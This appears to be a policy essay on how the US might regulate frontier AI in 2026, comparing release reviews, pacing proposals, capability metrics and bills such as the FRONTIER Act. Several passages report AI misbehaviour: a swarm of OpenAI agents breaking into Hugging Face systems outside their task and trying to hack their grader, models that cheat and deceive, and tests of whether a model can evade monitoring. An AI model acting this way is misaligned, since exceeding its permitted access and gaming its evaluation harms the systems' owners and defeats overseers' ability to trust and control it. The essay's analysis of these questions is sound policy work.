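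At METR's growth rate, 27 hours becomes about 272 after a year. With a 30-day review, the public would have about 225 hours then and would reach 272 a month later. The gap grows from about 5 hours to 47 over the year, but the public is still one month behind. Always using last month's model is a real loss for customers, but the loss is the same every year.

The delay compounds if it slows work on the next model. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each one to build its successor. If a 30-day review also keeps the developer's own researchers away from the model, each cycle takes 150 days and the doubling time for task length rises from 3.6 months to 4.5. After two years the best model would handle tasks only 40 per cent as long as it otherwise would, compared with 83 per cent if the review only delayed release by 30 days. The confidential testing framework is closer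 to this case than the order suggests, because under its leaked terms a developer's employees may have limited access to a model during review.

A delay can also cause further delays, because sales help pay for the next model's chips. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion every 19 days. The company lost only a fraction of that, because Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days when the order came and its older models stayed available. If a tenth of its sales had depended on Fable 5, the loss would have been about $245 million, roughly half of one per cent of what the company has committed to spend on computing in an average year. A developer with less revenue and the same bills would find such a loss harder to absorb.

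### What the 2026 delays did

There is little sign that the June restrictions frightened other companies into releasing fewer models. In the week of Anthropic's share sale in November, a roundup by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer of Qwen. OpenAI did stop training and testing its most capable models in September, but it did so voluntarily, to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying this came at a "real competitive cost".

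The controls also did not visibly slow Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic finished three more unreleased internal models between July and October. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's staff were using models that no customer could buy. This fits the simple lag. The June letter took a product away from customers, but it left the research almost untouched after two weeks in which Anthropic's foreign staff could not work on Mythos 5.

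The damage to American companies' reputation abroad is harder to judge. In the first weeks, the risk-analysis firm RANE warned that the limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales, but this was a forecast, not a count of lost contracts. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic was putting together two consecutive profitable quarters. A large immediate loss is therefore unlikely.

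Foreign buyers could still react slowly, because companies choose suppliers for years at a time. A hospital in Toronto now knows that it can lose its software on a Friday evening because of a letter from Washington. Suppose it sees a 5 per cent chance each year of another interruption, which would cost it $2 million. It should then be willing to pay up to $100,000 a year for a backup. A short, unexplained ban can therefore do harm after it ends, whereas a published 30-day review doesn't give customers the same reason to buy a backup.

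### Chinese models: price or policy?

Open-weight models are the obvious backup, and the best of them are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models widely. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. The chairs called the trend a security risk that would take years to reverse.

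The chairs attribute this to the models being cheap, easy to customise and effective, rather than to the June restrictions. There is a similar price gap between American and Chinese models that customers use over the internet. Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, while Alibaba's Qwen4 Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. A job that used a million of each would cost $18 with Google and $6 with Alibaba. Changing Washington's release rules would not close that gap. Mowshowitz still considers Qwen4 Max poor value because it is well behind the leaders in ability.

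A company that switches models to save money would move its routine, high-volume work first and keep the strongest American model for hard problems. If it were instead worried that Washington might cut off its access, it would keep its main supplier and add a second model that nobody can switch off. The chairs' explanation fits the first pattern. Some companies may have had both motives, and the fear of losing access would matter more to foreign buyers, whom the chairs were not studying.

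Mowshowitz reports a very large gap between open and closed models on the independent Artificial Analysis index, and no open model in Fable's class. For now, customers who need the best model cannot switch to a Chinese open model, even if they dislike the rules. A delay would matter most for mid-range models, where a Chinese alternative is good enough, but a security review has the least reason to hold those models.

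### The developers ask for a slower pace

All of this assumes that faster is better. In September 2026 Amodei, who heads the company that the government restricted in June, disputed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He does not play down the harm from delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants developers to improve their models more slowly.

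His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

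Training would continue under his plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to bring in China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

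Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. He thought seeking extra time made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers have something to study. The delay he wants is far longer than any Washington has imposed. If models would otherwise reach a critical level in one year, delaying that by a year would mean stretching METR's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. Progress would still be fast, close to the seven-month doubling time METR measured for the six years to early 2025.

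On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing in general. He still rejects a halt, which he thinks would be impossible to achieve and would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safeguards improve. Altman goes further than Amodei in worrying that people could lose control of even a perfectly well-behaved system if they no longer understood it. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards,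 so that a careful company does not lose ground to its rivals.

### How would anyone measure a limit?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p. The average error over many tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

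Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that nobody will pass until monitoring of AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. He argues that ordinary tests go out of date, while perplexity has tracked progress since GPT-2.

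Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but showed that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability, because reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

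| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap based on loss would have missed most of the progress of those years.

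Kaplan also expects developers to game the number, and to respond to a cap by doing more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score, which is roughly what went wrong at Hugging Face. Counting computing power would work no better, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked 2023 order.

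He would combine tests of a model's ability after all training is complete, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. He also suggests that a developer wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This delay would compound, and Kaplan wants it for that reason. It would slow the process that worries him and Amodei, whereas a pre-release review makes customers wait.

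Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses reasoning gains and is hard to compare between companies, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. So the two scientists disagree less about whether a limit is needed than about how far to rely on one number. Kaplan's evidence on that point is convincing. His preferred mixture would be harder to cheat, but also harder to write into a rule that a court or a rival could check.

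### Trump's refusal

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call, but Trump did not. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), arguing that restrictions could weaken the United States against China. Two weeks later he signed an accord with six companies that did not ask them to slow down. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

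How much a delay helps China depends on the length of the American lead. If the lead were six months, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of it in the public market, and a 90-day review half. The military lead would shrink less, because the government gets the model during the review. Chinese developers who distil American models would also have to wait until the model's release to copy it.

Slowing the research itself could let China catch up in ability as well as in sales. Amodei accepts this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and better protect American models against theft and copying. That might preserve the American lead while everyone slows, but it makes his third step harder, because China would be asked to cooperate with governments that were holding it back. The state-run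 Global Times called his proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

Trump's refusal did not rule out smaller steps. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump also showed in June that he would delay an American model when his own officials thought it dangerous. He seems to object to a standing limit that he does not control.

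### Protection from rivals

The call for restraint came from companies that were raising money on the promise of growth. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. METR's findings add to the suspicion, since they show Anthropic speeding up while he was calling for a slower pace. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery". *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) starts from that phrase. Goble thinks the danger could be real even if the motive were selfish, and asks instead whether a new company could afford to obey the rules.

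A capability limit and a compliance cost have opposite effects on competition, though critics often confuse them. A limit binds the leader first. While Anthropic and OpenAI wait at the threshold, followers can catch up cheaply, because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would not ask for a limit. Compliance costs favour large firms. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.1 per cent of its May revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay half of its sales.

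The companies have also made some sacrifices. OpenAI paused its best models and published figures that help its competitors, and embedded evaluators will see things that both companies would rather keep private. These sacrifices don't prove good faith, since both companies were about to face investors and regulators, but a pure marketing exercise would have required fewer of them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who opposed the slowdown, also had a commercial interest, because his company sells chips to all the competing developers.

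Anthropic's acceleration could mean that Amodei's warning was empty, or that no company can risk slowing down alone. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa take his account to show that each company can believe it is acting responsibly while the race as a whole is irresponsible. An agreement to slow down would solve that problem, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination will therefore need government support.

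## Which arrangements could coordinate developers without politicising them?

Government help with coordination can take many forms, and they leave officials with very different amounts of power. Five tests bring out the differences:

- **Coordination:** does the arrangement supply something that competing developers cannot arrange alone, such as common safety tests or a shared limit on pace?
- **Rivals:** does it keep several developers in the market and leave room for new ones?
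- **Published rules:** can a developer read in advance what it has to do?
- **Appeal:** can it take a decision to a court that could overturn it in time to matter?
- **Durability:** would it work the same way under a new president, including one who disliked a particular company?

The 2026 approval system partly passes the first test, because officials can hold back a dangerous model, and it has kept rivals in the market. But its framework is confidential, a developer has little chance of winning in court, and a new president could revoke the executive order behind it.

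### Supervising the company

Any law on frontier AI needs a trigger that determines whom it covers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the bill to show why such triggers fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, released at about the same time, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce synthetic training data. A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for them.

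Rules about how AI is used reach too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job or a loan. An employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Such rules also burden developers' customers, who cannot tell whether a model has learned to deceive them.

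Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, which means supervising the company as a whole, as US regulators do with banks and insurers. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. A regulator can approve a medicine once because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by changing what it does elsewhere. An AI developer can do the same by guarding its algorithms badly or letting an unreliable model monitor its security. The duties could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and they do not choose a level.

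A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Banking law already deals with this by counting companies under common control together. The harder objection is that the cost of matching a model falls quickly, so a company far below the threshold could soon build a dangerous model like Mythos. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

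The banking comparison also suggests a risk of informal pressure. Bank examiners' ratings are confidential, and banks seldom sue supervisors they will have to deal with for decades. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which put pressure on banks over customers such as payday lenders, whose business was legal in many states. Entity-based regulation could lead to the same kind of pressure unless Congress wrote the duties into law and required supervisors to publish their demands.

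### Private auditors with a public licence

Few people who understand frontier models work for the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a mix of public and private governance. Ball explains how it could work in *What Should Be Done*, an essay he wrote for Hyperdimensional in June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI. Private bodies would employ the experts and audit the developers, and the government would license the auditors, as it does in accounting. These bodies could offer better pay than the civil service and buy computing power quickly, and foreign governments might trust them more than they would an American agency. Certification could be compulsory, or it could bring protection from lawsuits or access to federal contracts.

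Ball accepts that such auditors would at first only check whether a developer followed a safety plan it wrote itself. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, and that auditors working inside the companies could learn enough to agree on common standards.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, goes further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

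| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety plan, register and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

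The yearly auditor checks whether the developer has followed its plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), verifiers can see unredacted records and question staff, and their work covers models that a developer uses only internally. They must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot keep bad findings from the government.

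They apply a loose standard, under which a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $300 billion to society, with a 10 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, would pass because the expected loss is $200 billion.

The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and many bonds with top ratings later failed. A verifier that writes harsh reports could likewise lose its client. The Commerce Department could assign verifiers instead, but that would give officials another way to reward or punish a company.

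Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model, replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. It also complains that the government could step in only when a catastrophe was imminent, and wants it to have milder tools earlier. A published scale of penalties for unfixed faults could provide such tools without giving the government much more discretion.

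The trigger repeats SB 1047's mistake of missing capable models trained with less computing power, such as o1-mini. The bill would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by rule but not lower it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint that official, so if the bill had been law in 2026, Howard Lutnick would have chosen the person who licensed the verifiers.

The system would also start slowly. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after enactment, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in January 2027, verification might not begin until mid-2028. If METR's trend held, the length of task that models can handle would have doubled five times by then.

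### A licence or a stop order

Under a full licensing law, a developer could not release a covered model until an agency approved it. The Center for American Progress proposes a narrower arrangement, in which Congress would set clear requirements for frontier models and give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

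A licence and a stop order differ most when officials do nothing. An agency that is short of staff, or annoyed with a company, can block a model by not processing its licence application, but if the agency has to issue a stop order, the model goes ahead unless somebody signs a decision and defends it. American merger law is a compromise between the two. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can proceed unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

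The FRONTIER Act uses stop orders, in four steps:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
2. A provisional order can then halt the model's development, sale or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
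3. To go on, the Secretary must make a full written finding. The final order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it takes a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Lutnick's public silence in June 2026 would have broken that rule. But while Lutnick's controls lasted 18 days, the time limits would allow a provisional order followed by a final one to last 135, long enough for METR's measure to more than double. The developer would therefore rely mainly on a quick hearing for protection.

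The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much of the improvisation of 2026, but an official could still use export controls on a model below the 10^26 threshold, or argue that the restriction had a different purpose.

Congressional override is hard to arrange because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Congress would do better to make every restriction expire unless lawmakers vote to extend it.

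### An antitrust bargain

AI developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without legal penalties. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any developer using the safe harbour be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Other companies could then run those models and compete with one another, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

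The proposal responds to China's lead in open models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so it completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers.

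The Manhattan Institute concedes that few models would be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and also safe to publish without hurting their developers' business. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the best Chinese open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, so an American release much older than that would attract few users. Yet Ball notes that developers earn back a large part of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. The terms would also have to say what a developer owes if its models fail the evaluation, because otherwise it could keep the legal protection by building only models too dangerous to share.

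The bargain works well for sharing warnings about attackers, but less well for coordinating the pace of development, because an agreement to delay better products is close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. Congress would have to permit such an agreement explicitly, and should require the companies to publish its terms so that they could not use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

### Utility rules and a public provider

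*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes two policies together. The government would build data centres, train models on them, organise public data and hire its own experts. Private companies would keep operating alongside this public effort, under rules drawn from public utility law. One rule would separate chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers, so that none could ruin competitors by overcharging them, as a railway that owns a coal mine can do to other mines. Another would require companies that provide infrastructure to serve all customers on equal terms.

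Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, criticises both halves of the proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He considers hiring the biggest obstacle, because the best engineers want high pay, a clear mission and a supportive workplace, and the government struggles to offer all three at once. He adds that, unlike an electricity company, which cannot leave its customers, AI companies face foreign competitors and could move abroad. He also thinks the paper he is responding to ignores the contractors who run the Energy Department's national laboratories and have built public supercomputers for decades.

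Lockwood's best point, about the laboratories, leaves room for a public provider that private contractors build and run. He was less convincing about dependence on suppliers. In response to the paper's warning that a contractor might withhold a critical product over a political difference, he asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to drop two limits on military use is at least a partial example, although the government ended the relationship. If the Pentagon had had its own model, it would have had less reason to threaten the company.

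Cost limits a public provider more than hiring does. Anthropic has committed about $52 billion a year to computing, roughly a quarter of the federal government's $200 billion research budget. A public provider could afford models behind the frontier that are useful to scientists and public agencies, but it would struggle to match the leading developers.

The plan's equal-treatment rules do better on the tests than its public model, because the rules are published and courts can enforce them against any cloud company. The public model would be under the president's authority, and he could change how it talks about politics more easily than he could with a private model.

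### Public ownership after a failure

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the companies only if investors abandon them, and then split each in two. Research would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional public bodies would run the computing like a water utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil service pay.

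Buying after a crash would cost far less than buying now, and letting shareholders lose their money would avoid rewarding reckless spending. But the pay cut would probably drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable, and officials would decide what the models were for. The essay appeared in August 2026, when technology shares were falling. Both companies have since raised more money, so a crash looks less likely, though their huge bills mean it could still happen.

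### An allied partnership or a central project

Two other designs would bring frontier developers together. One is an allied partnership, which would join several democracies and their companies in one venture. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggested including Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain.

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a useful precedent. Governments founded it in 1964, and an American private company, Comsat, managed it and at first held a majority stake. Countries later held shares in proportion to their use of the network, so the American share fell. A similar AI venture could pool money and security, and offer members access on agreed terms. A president who tried to cut off an ally or punish one of the companies would face objections from the other members.

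Intelsat also shows how such an arrangement can limit competition. Its members had to consult it before using separate international satellites that might harm it economically, and President Reagan cleared the way for private American rivals only in 1984. Twenty years of protection from competitors would be a very long time in AI. A president can also withdraw from a treaty, as Trump did from a nuclear arms agreement with Russia in 2019.

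A single national project would coordinate developers the most, because it would end the race between American companies. Its managers could spend an extra month on testing without losing customers. Congress could, for example, require several people to approve any copying of the model weights, give a separate safety team the power to stop a training run, and let outside inspectors see everything.

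These checks would mostly depend on people whom the president could remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. When there are several companies, a researcher who objects can move to a competitor and say why, but in a secret project with no rivals, they would have no competitor to join and might break the law by speaking.

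### How the designs compare

The ratings in this table are judgements, and most of them would change with the details of a law.

| Design | Coordination | Rivals | Published rules | Court appeal | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval system of 2026 | Partial | Yes | No | Very limited | Poor |
| Supervision of the company | Good on safety, none on pace | Yes | Trigger yes, duties undecided | Possible, but banks rarely use it | Fair |
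| Licensed verifiers | Good on safety, none on pace | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Fair |
| Full licence by statute | Strong | Favours large firms | Yes, if Congress writes them | Yes, but slow | Fair |
| Stop order by statute | Good in emergencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a quick hearing | Fair |
| Antitrust bargain | Good on security, possible on pace | Yes, and helps newcomers | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Utility rules | Access to computing only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
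| Public provider | Research and public uses | Adds one | Few | Little | Poor |
| Public ownership after a failure | Partial | Fewer | Few | Little | Poor |
| Allied partnership | Strong | Few | Treaty terms | Depends on the treaty | Fair |
| Central project | Strongest | None | Mostly secret | Little | Poor |

The designs that coordinate developers most tend to do worst on the other tests, because they replace several decision-makers with one. The modest designs are easier to combine. Verifiers could find a problem, a stop order could deal with an emergency, and an antitrust safe harbour could let the companies warn each other in the meantime. None of these would slow the whole industry, so Amodei's pacing plan would need a further law.

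### What Congress has before it

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. They divided the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none of it had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. That legislation would give the government's testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget.

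The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is simpler. Companies would have to stay able to shut down their most powerful systems, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with a fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, because the attack started inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

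The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make a Commerce Department order the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security. If both passed unchanged, a developer might not know whose order to obey.

Several other proposals would go further:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal spent September pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill, reports Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
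- Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on developers, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would also pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
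- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue a developer when its AI does something that would be unlawful if a person did it.

Liability like that in the CLAIM Act would need the fewest officials, because courts would award damages after harm occurred. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without anyone in Washington taking a position. But no company could pay for a disaster that cost trillions, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst risks.

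### After the November elections

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

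Trump's position is unclear. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the midterm defeat could make him doubt his advisers and companies are softening their opposition. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 election, partly because Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. One of the Democrats' ideas is a federal charter for AI companies, like those that banks hold. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us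 About AI* warns against reading too much into the local votes on data centres, since 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio.

Hashim's forecast seems too confident. Winning over four Republican senators is possible, but a president who signed a law on model approvals would give up discretion he now has. He may still prefer a moderate bill if the alternative is two years of fighting over AI in every hearing.

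The elections have already changed the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Rep. Obernolte's office defended this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that the outline also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors, and that Obernolte has not signed on.

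The technology industry wants a single national rulebook. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes. One rulebook would be cheaper for developers than many. But state laws help with the test of durability, because they would stay in force if a president stopped enforcing federal law. The FRONTIER Act has a similar safeguard, since state attorneys general who opted in could sue developers themselves.

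Democrats can begin oversight without Trump's signature. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January their committees can also subpoena the testing framework that the administration has refused to release. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the committees to ask about companies' donations to the White House ballroom and about bias in models' answers. Questions about donations could expose the private favours that critics of the present system fear, but questions about bias would bring lawmakers close to telling developers what their models should say.
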